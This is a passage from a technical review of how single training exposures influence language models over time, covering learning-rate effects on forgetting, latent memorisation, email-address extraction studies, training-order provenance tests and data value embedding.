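The measured peaks fit this account only roughly. The early group's average learning rate was about eleven times the late group's, but its peak was only about four times as high. The delay before the first checkpoint probably explains much of this mismatch, because early copies lose more of their gain in those first few hundred updates.

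Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, describe a similar product for AdamW, the optimizer that Ai2 used. AdamW shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which is called weight decay, so older updates gradually lose their share in the final weights. With λ for the strength of the weight decay, the share of the update at step i is

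share of update i = (learning rate at i) × λ × product over later steps j of (1 − learning rate at j × λ)

In the OLMo 2 stage, the weight decay coefficient λ was 0.1, and the learning rates after an early copy summed to about 0.74 on average. By this formula, weight decay would have removed only about 7% of an early update, but the measured effect fell by at least 79%. Almost all of the forgetting must therefore have come from later updates that changed the model's predictions.

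Bergsma and colleagues also found that the share alone does not predict which training data a finished model does best on. They had to add a factor that reduces the influence of early steps, because an update loses its effect as the model moves away from the weights it was calculated for. When the learning rate fell to zero, their finished models did best on batches from slightly before the end of training. The final effects in OLMo 2 have the same general shape but peak earlier.

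Under a constant learning rate, the peaks would be about equal, but the older copies would have had more time to fade, so the final model would show a clear recency effect. An influence score that divides by the learning rate at the exposure removes the first factor from the product, so it can show a recency effect even when the final effect is almost the same for older and newer copies.

### Copies add up

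Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers more than once. The final effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies:

| Copies | Effect (nats per token) | Effect per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0198 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.0201 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.0199 |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.0205 |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.0227 |

With 32 copies, a typical token became about twice as probable. Each number of copies from 2 to 16 had only about 100 pairs, and 32 copies had 40, so the small differences in the last column may be noise.

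For another 60 papers, the researchers put all four copies within 1% of the stage, or about 240 updates. The effect was 0.0757, close to the 0.0802 for four copies spread over the stage. This supports the assumption, used earlier to calculate a fact's plateau, that gains from separate exposures add up. It is weaker evidence about whether spacing matters in general, because when copies from any date leave about the same final effect, bunching them can't change the total much. With another schedule, a bunch near the start might leave much less than a bunch near the end.

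### Measuring elapsed training by the learning rate

If later updates cause the forgetting, the number of steps since an exposure predicts forgetting poorly, because a thousand steps near the end of a learning-rate schedule can change the model less than a hundred near the beginning. An obvious alternative is the sum of the learning rates over the steps since the exposure. Adam-family optimizers rescale the gradient, so the distance the weights move in each step depends mostly on the learning rate, and the sum approximates the total distance they travel.

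The best direct evidence comes from *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3 language models to answer a search query with a two-token code for the right web page. One exposure is one query-page pair. The paper plots how well the 4-billion-parameter model remembered a pair against the learning rate summed over the steps since that pair's last exposure. In one round of training, the page stayed among the model's first ten answers up to a sum of about 0.29. By 0.42 the model had forgotten half of the pairs, and above about 0.56 it had forgotten the rest.

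The number of training steps after a pair did not predict whether the model remembered it. In a later round, some pairs had about 5,900 steps after them, but the learning rate was falling and summed to only about 0.30 over those steps. The model remembered these pairs as well as pairs from nearer the end. At the peak learning rate, the same number of steps would have given a sum of 0.59, beyond the point at which the model forgot pairs in the earlier round.

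Xu and colleagues also varied the batch size from half to four times the original, scaling the learning rate in proportion. With a larger batch and a higher rate, a 0.6-billion-weight model learned more from each exposure, but the gain faded at the same speed when plotted against the learning rate summed over steps. Forgetting therefore followed the movement of the weights rather than the number of examples. This helps interpret Chang and colleagues' comparison of batch sizes, where the difference in forgetting looked much larger when measured in tokens than in steps.

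In OLMo 2, the falling learning rate changes both the rate at exposure and the summed learning rate afterwards. Another of their experiments separates these two factors by running the same examples in the same order under two schedules. For one group of pairs, the summed learning rate after exposure was almost equal (0.45 and 0.44), but the rate at exposure was 79% of the peak in one run and 35% in the other. Accuracy on these pairs rose by 6.2 percentage points in the first run and 0.3 in the second. A higher rate at exposure clearly made the model learn more. The accuracy gain was more than proportional to the rate, but accuracy depends on whether the right page comes first, so it need not rise in proportion to log-likelihood.

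The optimizer used no weight decay in these runs, so the forgetting must again have come from later updates. But a query and a two-token code are very different from a pretraining document. A page can also drop out of the top ten answers while the model still gives it a raised probability. The values of 0.42 and 0.56 shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models.

The summed learning rate is also likely to work best when the steps are small. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which tiny models of 6 million weights were trained on English and then on Spanish. At low learning rates, the rate times the number of steps needed to reach a given error in Spanish stayed constant. At high rates, the models forgot more English by the time they reached the same error in Spanish, so the damage from large steps can evidently depend on more than the summed learning rate.

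Banaei and colleagues' figures suggest the same pattern, although they did not plot their results this way. Copies inserted after update 20,000 were followed by about 2,000 updates on average and kept 82% of their measured peak. Across all insertion dates, copies kept only 68% after 1,000 to 2,000 updates. The same amount of training apparently erased less when the learning rate was low. Part of the gap is an artefact, because copies inserted after update 23,000 were measured at only one later checkpoint, so the measurements could not show any fading.

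### The effect after post-training

Developers usually train a model further to make it a useful assistant, which might erase the effect of a single document. Banaei and colleagues put both models through Ai2's full recipe for this training, with the same data in the same order. The recipe consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

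The effect fell from 0.0221 to 0.0155 after supervised fine-tuning, rose to 0.0199 after preference training, and was 0.0196 at the point corresponding to Ai2's released assistant. By this measure, 89% of the effect remained. This is less surprising given the low learning rates, which summed to about 0.20 over supervised fine-tuning, close to the sum following a copy inserted halfway through mid-training, and to only about 0.004 over preference training.

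The rise during preference training can't be new learning about the documents, because neither model trained on them again. The differences between documents also grew during this stage, so preference training may have enlarged likelihood differences in general. Measured in standard deviations across pairs, the effect fell from 0.71 to 0.55, or about 77% of its earlier size.

Post-training also substantially changed which documents showed the effect. The correlation between a pair's difference before and after the full post-training recipe was only 0.32. The average difference changed much less than the ranking of individual documents, so testing a finished assistant would often pick out different documents than testing the model before post-training.

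### Why Hubble shows a recency effect

In Hubble, by contrast, copies from the first quarter of training left no memorisation that Wei and colleagues could detect in the final model, while copies from the last quarter left a strong trace. Both experiments used models of about 1 billion weights and batches of about 2.1 million tokens, but they differed in many other ways:

| | Banaei and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
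|---|---|---|
| Training before the stage | 4 trillion tokens | None |
| Updates in the stage | 23,852 | 48,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.000074, falling in a straight line to zero | 0.0004, falling along a cosine to 0.00004 |
| Summed learning rate after the early copies | About 0.74 | About 6.3 |
| Copies of each text | One in the timing comparison | Up to 256, within a quarter of the run |
| Position of the copy | At the start of a context window | Between two other documents |
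| Surrounding data | Ai2's mid-training mixture | Filtered web pages |
| Comparison | Matched partner in two runs | Scores of separate models, with a control run |

The learning rate is probably the main reason the results differ. Summed over all steps after the first quarter of training, Hubble's learning rate was more than eight times the total that followed the early copies in OLMo 2. Weight decay also matters more over such a long stretch, and would by itself have removed nearly half of an early update. Hubble's learning rate never fell below a tenth of its peak, so the models could still learn something from the last copies, whereas in OLMo 2 the rate was almost zero by then.

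The learning rate summed over the entire OLMo 2 stage was about 0.89, close to the 0.72 for the last quarter of Hubble's training alone. By this measure, the earliest and latest copies in OLMo 2 were not much further apart than copies at opposite ends of that quarter. Hubble's early copies were much older than any that Banaei and colleagues tested, so the two results are compatible.

The starting point may also matter, because a model changes far more in its first 100 billion tokens than it does after four trillion, so early updates may lose their effect faster. The number of copies is a less likely explanation. The effect in OLMo 2 grew in proportion to the number of copies up to 32, and a larger effect should be easier to detect in Hubble's early group. Position within the window could change the size of the gain, but there is no obvious reason why it would favour late copies over early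 ones.

Repeating the OLMo 2 insertions with a constant learning rate, but the same model, documents and data order, would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the early copies should end up clearly weaker than the late ones.

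## What a finished model still holds of old and recent exposures

A forgetting curve may fall because later updates erased what the model learned from the text, or because the information is still in the weights but doesn't reach the output. The difference matters when judging how an early exposure influences a finished model, because information that is only inaccessible can reappear in the output.

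### Lost access and erasure

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a model can retain knowledge it fails to recall. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall all the facts. They then trained it only on new people, whose answers came from the same range as group B's. Recall of group A dropped quickly, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly. The model never trained on group A again, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the drop.

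They explain this with a simplified memory in which each person has an input vector that is partly common to everyone. If α is the strength of the common part, learning the new facts moves the internal state of every old fact in nearly the same way:

rate of change of an old fact's state ≈ −α × (average error gradient of the new facts)

The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the whole group has moved to a region where the output favours the new answers. The network also rescales each state to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the differences between facts. Eventually this hurts the new facts too, and training reverses the shift. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow decline. In the simplified memory, undoing only the common part of the weight change restored group A almost completely. In a pretrained language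 model, removing a single direction from each weight update also brought old facts back.

When the new answers came from the whole range, the common push largely cancelled out, and Palit and colleagues saw only gradual forgetting. Ordinary pretraining batches mix many subjects and so more closely resemble this case, which suggests that the smooth forgetting curves measured in OLMo are probably mostly due to erosion. A sudden loss of access seems more likely when training switches to a narrow dataset, as it often does after pretraining.

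A model's ability to use an old fact may depend more on later training than on how it learned the fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on one invented fact and then on ten others, one at a time. The model answered about 8% of questions on the first fact correctly when each later fact was presented as a repeated statement, and about 46% when each was presented through varied examples. Changing the form of the first fact's training made no clear difference. In a related experiment, facts that the model could no longer use had kept most of their gain in log-likelihood, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that a fact has been erased.

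A fall in log-likelihood is better evidence of forgetting, but it isn't conclusive either. Psychologists have long tested for hidden memories by measuring "savings", which *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) defines as faster relearning after apparent forgetting. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies this test to speech models that had switched from one language to another, and reports that they had an advantage in relearning the first language. Injecting a probe fact a second time, into both the original run and its control, would show whether the original run learns the fact faster than the control even after its forgetting curve has returned to zero.

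### Training order in the likelihoods

Many texts together can reveal the order in which a model trained on them, even when the trace of any one text is too faint to detect. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model derives from another. A palimpsest is a parchment reused after its earlier writing was erased.

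Suppose that a developer suspects a product of being a fine-tuned copy of its own model. The developer takes a random sample of its training sequences and calculates

test statistic = rank correlation between training step and (log-likelihood in the suspect model − log-likelihood in a reference model)

The reference is a model known to be independent of the run, and subtracting its log-likelihood corrects for how predictable each text is. In one test on 20 million tokens, Kuditipudi and colleagues found no significant correlation without a reference (p = 0.21), even though the model had trained on the sequences. With a similar Pythia model as the reference, the p-value was 8 × 10⁻²⁰.

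If the suspect model has no connection with the run, its likelihoods can't depend on the order in which the developer shuffled the data. Any correlation between the two is then due to chance, and a standard formula gives the probability of one that large. The calculation requires shuffled data but no held-out texts, and it is valid whatever the texts are about.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 published fine-tunes, 29 derived from Pythia and 12 from OLMo models. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of the Pythia fine-tunes and below 10⁻⁴ for all 12 OLMo fine-tunes. They also found that a Pythia model labelled as trained on deduplicated data had almost certainly been trained on the version with duplicates, because its likelihoods followed the order of that version.

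These tiny p-values come from large samples, not from strong effects. The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. For a correlation ρ in a sample of n sequences, the test uses

t = ρ × √[(n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)]

With a million sequences, a correlation of 0.01 gives t = 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³, even though training order accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the variation in the ranks. The test can therefore show that a trace of the order exists, but it can't identify when the model was trained on a particular document.

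The trace lasts a long time. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the order of the first 70,000 steps was still detectable after 70,000 more (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶). In OLMo, the order of the first pass through the data was detectable after a further 544 billion tokens. For the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, the p-value was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ before post-training and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ afterwards. By the formula above, both values correspond to a correlation of only about 0.008. This is consistent with the almost flat final effect that Banaei and colleagues found in the mid-training of a smaller OLMo 2 model.

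Biderman and colleagues recount that Pythia's developers had predicted the model would memorise later data more, but their initial experiments suggested that the order of the data made no difference. Researchers confirmed the predicted recency effect only with more sensitive methods. The correlations are so small that a test on a few thousand texts could easily miss the effect.

### Training order in the activations

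A model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, can also carry information about training order. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a finished 1-billion-weight Llama model on six datasets in turn, making five passes through each. The datasets contained questions and answers about different famous people, with a random string replacing each name so the model couldn't use what it already knew about them.

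They then asked the model a new kind of question about each person, such as what the string meant, and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations for each dataset and projected the six averages onto a plane. The averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order the datasets were trained on. The learning rate was constant, so a shrinking step size can't explain this.

To test whether they could also date the model's exposure to individual people, they trained linear classifiers, which assign a weight to each activation and add up the results. The classifiers were trained on 80% of the people in two datasets and tested on the other 20%. Accuracy was above 90% for the first and last datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. It was lower for neighbouring datasets, especially early ones.

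Training on an old dataset again as a seventh stage moved its average to the recent end of the line. Training on one dataset for fifteen passes instead of five also moved its average in that direction. An average's position therefore reflects both recency and the amount of training, so an old dataset could look recent if the model trained on it heavily. After 30 further passes through all six datasets mixed together, the classifiers still separated the first from the last with about 63% accuracy. For a model that had trained on the mixture from the start, their accuracy was 50%.

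Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the classifiers merely detect lower loss or greater confidence on recent data, which the model may fit better. They used a model fine-tuned in two stages and chose training examples for the classifiers so that both stages had nearly the same joint distribution of six activation statistics, including overall size. They did the same for seven output statistics, including entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. In each case, they compared the results with classifiers trained on random samples of the same size. Matching reduced accuracy more than random sampling at only two of the last ten token positions. Matching the stages on measures of confidence over longer continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but accuracy remained well above chance.

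These checks make a simple difference in loss or confidence an unlikely explanation, but they cover only the statistics the experimenters matched. The direction that separates people the model has trained on from those it hasn't also puts the six datasets in order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that both patterns might reflect some notion of confidence in the model, so the classifiers may be detecting degree of familiarity rather than time of training.

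These results come from fine-tuning in separate stages, whereas in pretraining, documents about the same person are usually scattered through the run. Single examples also left a much weaker trace. When every person appeared in both stages but with different questions, the classifiers identified a question's stage correctly only about 60% of the time, and training on the mixed data removed even that signal.

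### Text that seems forgotten and comes back

A model can later reproduce some text that it once failed to reproduce. Duan, Khona and colleagues reported this in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (2025, first released as a 2024 preprint), using a 1-billion-weight Pythia model. They gave the model 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the next 64 tokens of the original. They looked only at sequences that were hard to compress and had appeared once.

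For some sequences, the model's continuation was more than 50 edits from the original text at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 edits away at some point in the next 10,000 steps, without another exposure. Duan and colleagues suspected that the memory was still in the weights at step 10,000, so they took that checkpoint and added small random changes to every weight. They did this 200 times and kept the best continuation for each sequence. This recovered many of the sequences that the model would later reproduce, but not those that it never memorised or had yet to encounter. Drawing 200 continuations from the unchanged model did not recover the lost text.

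However, the log-likelihood of these sequences had not fallen to the level of forgotten text. Duan and colleagues found much lower loss on them than on the other two groups, and recommend using loss to detect them. The experiment therefore shows that failure to reproduce a text is a poor test of forgetting, but it does not show that a trace survives after the gain in log-likelihood has gone.

Duan and colleagues also report that memorisation fluctuated without any overall decline, which seems to contradict the forgetting curves. But their Pythia checkpoints were 3,000 steps apart, and most of the forgetting after a single exposure can happen in fewer steps. The edit count also changes little for the great majority of sequences, which the model can't reproduce at any checkpoint.

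Later work suggests that near-copies in the training text or formulaic wording helped the model reproduce some of these sequences. Duan and colleagues excluded sequences that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but this filter misses near-copies with small differences. Their printed examples include a standard reply from an Ubuntu chat bot and a website disclaimer. Huang and colleagues found that Pythia could produce some formulaic sequences like these before training on them. The sequences in the control groups may have been less formulaic, so the model's failure to produce them doesn't rule out this explanation.

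Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, examined the role of later text more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights) on Wikipedia passages with real email addresses inserted, each exactly once. After each tenth of the run, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts from web pages and searched its output for the addresses. Some addresses appeared at one checkpoint, disappeared at the next and returned later, when the new training data shared fragments with them.

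Other addresses were absent from the output at the first checkpoint after their exposure and appeared only later. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation. To test its cause, they returned to the checkpoint before each address became extractable, removed the later text that contained the names in the address, and retrained. After this, 167 of the 177 addresses no longer appeared.

That is strong evidence that the later data mattered, but it probably overstates the role of the shared names. When Borkar and colleagues replaced all the intervening data with fresh text in a separate test of four addresses, the addresses became extractable in only about 36% of trials. Many assisted addresses might therefore have disappeared after almost any change to the data. Removing the same amount of unrelated text would show how much of the effect is specific to the names.

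### The trigger and the source

In such cases, the text that triggers a behaviour may not be the text that supplied its content. Later documents about people called John can make a model produce one John's email address, even though the full address occurred only in an earlier document. Attribution based on when the address first appeared in the output would point to the later documents rather than to the one that contained it. Borkar and colleagues removed only the later text, so they would need a run without the original exposure to confirm that the model had not assembled the address from common names and domains.

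How much each exposure appears to contribute depends on the measure used. Suppose a model produces an address only when its total log-likelihood is above −3 nats. The original exposure raises it from −12 to −3.5, and later text with the same name raises it to −2.8. If the gains are additive, the original exposure contributed 8.5 nats and the later text 0.7. But removing either one would stop the model from producing the address. Measured by output, each exposure therefore accounts for the whole behaviour, and the two removal effects add up to twice the total. With the harbour pages described earlier, single removals instead understated the combined effect.

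Log-likelihood is usually the better measure for dividing influence between the two exposures, because it doesn't attribute the entire change to the exposure that contributed the last small part. Output is more useful for deciding how to prevent a leak, since removing the trigger may be enough to stop the model in question from producing the address. Other text with the same names might make the address extractable again, so this protection could be temporary.

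The training data that triggers recovery can be unrelated to the recovered facts. Palit and colleagues' model recovered some of its knowledge of group A while fine-tuning on biographies of other people. This training first made recall of group A collapse, then raised it again, though not to its level before fine-tuning.

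## Data value embedding: estimating the effect of removing one example at one step

Borkar and colleagues had to retrain a model for every email address whose cause they wanted to test. Nobody can do that for every document in a pretraining corpus. Data value embedding, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates the effect of removing any training example at any step from the record of a single run. Their estimates show influence rising gradually through the later part of pretraining, whereas the final effect of a document in OLMo 2 hardly depended on when the model trained on it. Much of this apparent conflict comes from dividing each score by the learning rate.

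### Removing one appearance

The quantity to estimate comes from *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019). They wanted to find training examples that made a classifier worse so that developers could delete them. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the plain update rule without momentum or other refinements.

Take two SGD runs that are identical except that the second leaves out one example at step t. The step-specific removal effect is

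removal effect = (test loss of the final model without the example at step t) − (test loss of the final model with it)

A positive value means the example helped. The test loss can be the loss on any text, including the example itself. A text that appears twice has two removal effects, one for each appearance. Rege likewise attributes influence to an "occurrence" rather than to an example's identity.

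The definition covers every consequence of the removal, including those unrelated to the example's content. In Speck and Shepard's small models, changing one row of one batch eventually shifted the likelihood of a passage that neither model had trained on. An exact measurement of the removal effect in one such run would include that shift.

### Following one update to the end

Without the example, the weights after step t differ from the original ones by η g, where η is the learning rate at that step and g is the example's gradient. (Wang and colleagues add up the gradients in a batch. If the training program averages them, this gap must be divided by the batch size.)

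At the next step, both runs train on the same batch but from slightly different weights, so their gradients differ. For a small gap d, the difference is about H d. Here H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the batch's gradient changes as each weight moves, or the curvature of the loss. The update therefore changes the gap to

new gap ≈ d − η H d = (I − η H) d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The same thing happens at every later step. Multiplying the final gap by v, the gradient of the test loss at the final weights, gives the unrolled formula:

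removal effect ≈ v · (I − η_T H_T) … (I − η_{t+1} H_{t+1}) η_t g

with T for the last step. The learning rate enters twice, as it did in OLMo 2: once in the initial gap, and again in the later factors, which shrink the gap where the curvature is positive.

A model with a single weight makes this concrete. Suppose that it trains for four steps with learning rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, that the curvature is always 1, and that the example's gradient and the test gradient are both 1. The same example could appear at any of the steps:

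| Step | Learning rate | Later factors | Removal effect | Removal effect ÷ learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.202 | 0.504 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.216 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | none | 0.1 | 1 |

The example moves the weight four times as far at step 1 as at step 4, but later training undoes half of that movement. Removing the example has the largest effect at step 2. With a constant learning rate of 0.25, which adds up to the same total, the effects at steps 1 to 4 would be 0.105, 0.141, 0.188 and 0.25, a plain recency effect.

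### Why influence functions ignore the step

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example from the finished model alone:

influence = v · (Hessian of the total training loss)⁻¹ g

Every term in the formula, including the gradient g, is computed at the final weights, and no term depends on the training step. Two identical examples have the same gradient at those weights, so they get the same score even if they were used at different steps. In the one-weight model, the total curvature over four steps is 4, and the score is 0.25 for every step.

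This is reasonable if training always ends at the same optimum, because the order of the data then doesn't affect the result. But training for large language models usually makes about one pass through the data and stops well short of an optimum.

Wang and colleagues also derive the influence function from the unrolled formula. They suppose that the example is equally likely to appear at any step of a long run, and that the weights, the curvature and the learning rate stay the same throughout. For a single weight with curvature h, adding up the effects over all possible steps gives

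η + η(1 − ηh) + η(1 − ηh)² + … = 1/h

The learning rate cancels, and dividing by the number of steps gives the influence function. Even under these favourable assumptions, the score is an average over possible steps, so it can't show which step mattered.

### Later data that teaches the same thing

Computing the Hessian of a large network at every step is infeasible. Wang and colleagues replace it with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, a standard approximation that they build from the gradients of the examples in the batch. Each example with gradient g′ contributes the matrix g′g′ᵀ, which acts only on the component of a parameter change along g′.

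They also separate the test gradient v from the rest of the unrolled formula. What remains is a vector for each appearance of an example, its data value embedding. With the approximate Hessian, it satisfies

embedding of an example at step t = η_t g − η_t × sum over all later examples of (g′ · g) × (embedding of the later example)

The embedding starts as the example's own update, and each later example whose gradient overlaps with that update reduces it. An early text on quantum computing therefore has less influence if many similar texts follow.

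A later gradient that overlaps with an earlier one shrinks the earlier example's influence whether the two point in the same or opposite directions. An opposite gradient makes g′ · g negative, but it also reverses the later example's embedding, so the two signs cancel. A later text that contradicts an earlier one can therefore reduce the earlier text's score, just as a repetition does. A low score means that the final model would be much the same without the example, but it doesn't show whether later text repeated the example's content or overwrote it.

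Wang and colleagues stress that declining influence is not the same as forgetting. The effect of removing an example can shrink because the model trained with it loses what it learned, or because the model trained without it learns the same thing from other data. If a made-up fact never occurs again, the second model has little chance to learn it, so the fact's forgetting curve mostly measures the first cause. For ordinary documents, comparing the two runs measures both causes together. Plotting each run's log-likelihood separately would help to tell them apart.

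### Working backwards through the run

Measuring every removal effect exactly would take a new training run for each appearance of each example. Hara and colleagues avoid this by working backwards through a single run. They save the weights, learning rate and batch at every step, then start with the test gradient v and multiply it by each step's factor, from the last step to the first. At each step, the dot product of the resulting vector and an example's update is that example's score.

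One pass backwards scores all the training data for a single test loss, so each new test loss needs another pass. The saved weights also take up a lot of space, about 1.6 gigabytes per step for a model with 410 million weights stored at four bytes each.

Wang and colleagues instead save the gradient of each training example during the run and compute the embeddings backwards. The last step has no later data, so an embedding there is just the learning rate times the gradient. Each earlier step needs only embeddings that are already known. In the one-weight example, where the curvature of 1 is also the square of the gradient, the calculation runs as follows:

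step 4: 0.1
step 3: 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18
step 2: 0.3 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.18) = 0.216
step 1: 0.4 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.18 − 0.216) = 0.202

In a real network, a running matrix replaces the growing sum in brackets, so the program doesn't have to revisit every later example each time. Once the embeddings are stored, scoring any new test text takes only a dot product with that text's gradient.

Full gradients are still too large to store. Wang and colleagues compress them by random projection to 1,024 numbers per layer and treat the layers as independent, which ignores interactions between them. For a Pythia model with 410 million weights, trained on 1% of the Pile, the stored embeddings took up 171 gigabytes. After training, one A100 processor computed about 668 embeddings per second. The fastest influence-function program they knew of processed 42 per second because it recalculated every training example's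 gradient on the final model.

The calculation can also start from an intermediate checkpoint, which gives each example's estimated influence on the model at that point. Repeating this for several checkpoints produces an estimated forgetting curve for ordinary training data, without inserting probe facts.

### Three phases in the Pythia run

Wang and colleagues used the method to find which part of pretraining affects the final model most. They scored the batches of the Pythia run against the final model's loss on the Pile's validation set, then divided each batch's average score by its learning rate. These scores were very high briefly at the start, dropped and stayed low through the early and middle part of the run, then rose gradually until the end.

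They attribute the early peak to the size of the gradients, which were large at first and fell quickly over roughly the first 2,000 steps. The first batches therefore started with large scores, and the smaller gradients that followed did not shrink them to the level of later batches. After that, gradients changed much more slowly. Examples from the middle of the run started with scores similar to those of late examples, but more training followed them, so their scores ended up lower.

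The first 2,000 steps were also the warm-up, during which the learning rate rose to its peak of 0.0003. If it rose linearly, the rate at step 20 was a hundredth of the peak. Dividing the removal effect by the learning rate therefore makes the score at step 20 a hundred times larger relative to that of a batch at the peak rate. After the warm-up, the learning rate fell along a cosine curve, so the division also raises the scores of the last batches relative to those in the middle. Without the division, the score curve would be lower at both of its high ends, where the learning rate was low.

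The choice of optimizer further weakens the explanation of the early peak. The embeddings are calculated for SGD, where doubling a gradient doubles the weight update. Wang and colleagues trained the model with AdamW, which rescales gradients, so large early gradients don't necessarily produce large updates. The training code also scaled down gradients above a set size. The unrolled formula omits this clipping, which probably affected the first batches most.

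GPT-2 models trained from scratch showed the same three phases, both on 1% of the Pile and on three passes through a set of Wikipedia articles. When an already trained GPT-2 continued training on the Pile, influence did not rise at the end, but it did when the model continued on the Wikipedia articles instead. Wang and colleagues think the model continued on Wikipedia was overfitting its small dataset. The gradual rise therefore does not always occur when training on web text, and it may depend on how much the model still has to learn.

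### Choosing data only at the start and the end

If the middle of the run matters least, a developer could save money by selecting data only at the beginning and end. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method that draws twice as many examples as a batch needs, compares their gradients with those of a small validation batch, and keeps the half that match best. Applying the method at every step improved the model but was expensive. Applying it only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement, and applying it only in the early phase gave about half of the improvement.

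They estimate that the shorter schedule cut the computation needed for selection more than fivefold, which seems inconsistent with their other figures. The steps where they select make up less than a fifth of the run only if the run is shorter than 22,500 steps. Yet they also say the early phase is less than 4% of training, which means the run had more than 50,000 steps if that phase lasted the full 2,000.

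The experiment is good evidence that selection in the middle added little once the start and end were covered. It is weaker evidence for the influence scores, because it used gradient similarity to select the data and the scores only as a guide to when to use it. Selection also changed thousands of batches at once, while the scores estimate the effect of removing single examples. A run with the same number of selected batches, all in the middle, would test the low-influence phase more directly.

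Like reinforcement learning, data selection breaks the assumption that later data stays the same. The model's current gradients determine which examples it trains on next, so removing one early example could change many later batches.

### Comparing the estimates with real removals

Wang and colleagues checked their estimates against real removals only on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. In the main test, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on a tenth of the MNIST dataset, then removed 100 examples one at a time, retraining after each removal. Their estimates had a high rank correlation with the real effects, while estimates from influence functions had a very weak one. For a small convolutional network, the usual design for images, the correlation was 0.82 when an example was missing from only the last pass through the data and 0.68 when it was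 missing from every pass.

These tests provide little evidence about the three phases. Single-pass removals were always from the last pass, and removing an example from every pass measures only the combined effect of its early and late appearances. Neither shows whether the method correctly compares an early removal with a late one. The networks were also trained with SGD, so the tests couldn't reveal errors from applying an SGD formula to AdamW.

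Hara and colleagues had earlier tested the unrolled formula on sets of 200 examples. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is usually lower than Spearman's for the same data:

| Dataset | Logistic regression, unrolled | Logistic regression, influence function | Small network, unrolled | Small network, influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
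| 20Newsgroups (online posts) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The unrolled formula did better every time, but it was much less accurate on networks with just two layers of eight units than on logistic regression. Logistic regression has a bowl-shaped loss, so a small gap between two runs shrinks predictably. In a neural network, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the gap may not evolve as the formula assumes.

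Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested the method on language models trained with AdamW. Wang is one of the co-authors. They continued the training of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on instructions, removing 50 examples one at a time in each case. They also developed a version of the unrolled formula for AdamW. Removing an example changes the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights, and those changes carry over into later updates. The new version follows all of these changes, at about three times the cost. The table gives Spearman correlations with the real removal effects, across three learning rates:

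| Model | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

The SGD formula gives some information about models trained with AdamW, but much of its ranking is wrong. In both models, the lowest learning rate gave the best agreement.

These runs were also very short. GPT-2 trained for three epochs on 512 or 1,024 examples in batches of 32, which is at most 96 steps. The Llama run lasted 64 steps, and its learning rate was still rising when it ended because the warm-up was set to 100 steps. The Pythia run had more than 20,000 steps, and errors grow with the amount of training after a removal. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), scores for short stretches of training predicted the results of retraining, but scores for full runs did not.

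Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the error that doesn't grow with the length of training. However, the proof requires the learning rate and the curvature to fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the step number, and the maximum learning rate to be lower in longer runs. Warm-up followed by cosine decay doesn't meet the learning-rate condition. The three-phase finding therefore depends on an approximation that nobody has checked on a comparable run.

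### A rising score and a flat effect

Even if the Pythia scores were exact, they would not conflict with the OLMo 2 measurements. In the one-weight example, the removal effect is nearly level over the first three steps and then falls, while the divided score for the same run rises from 0.504 to 1.

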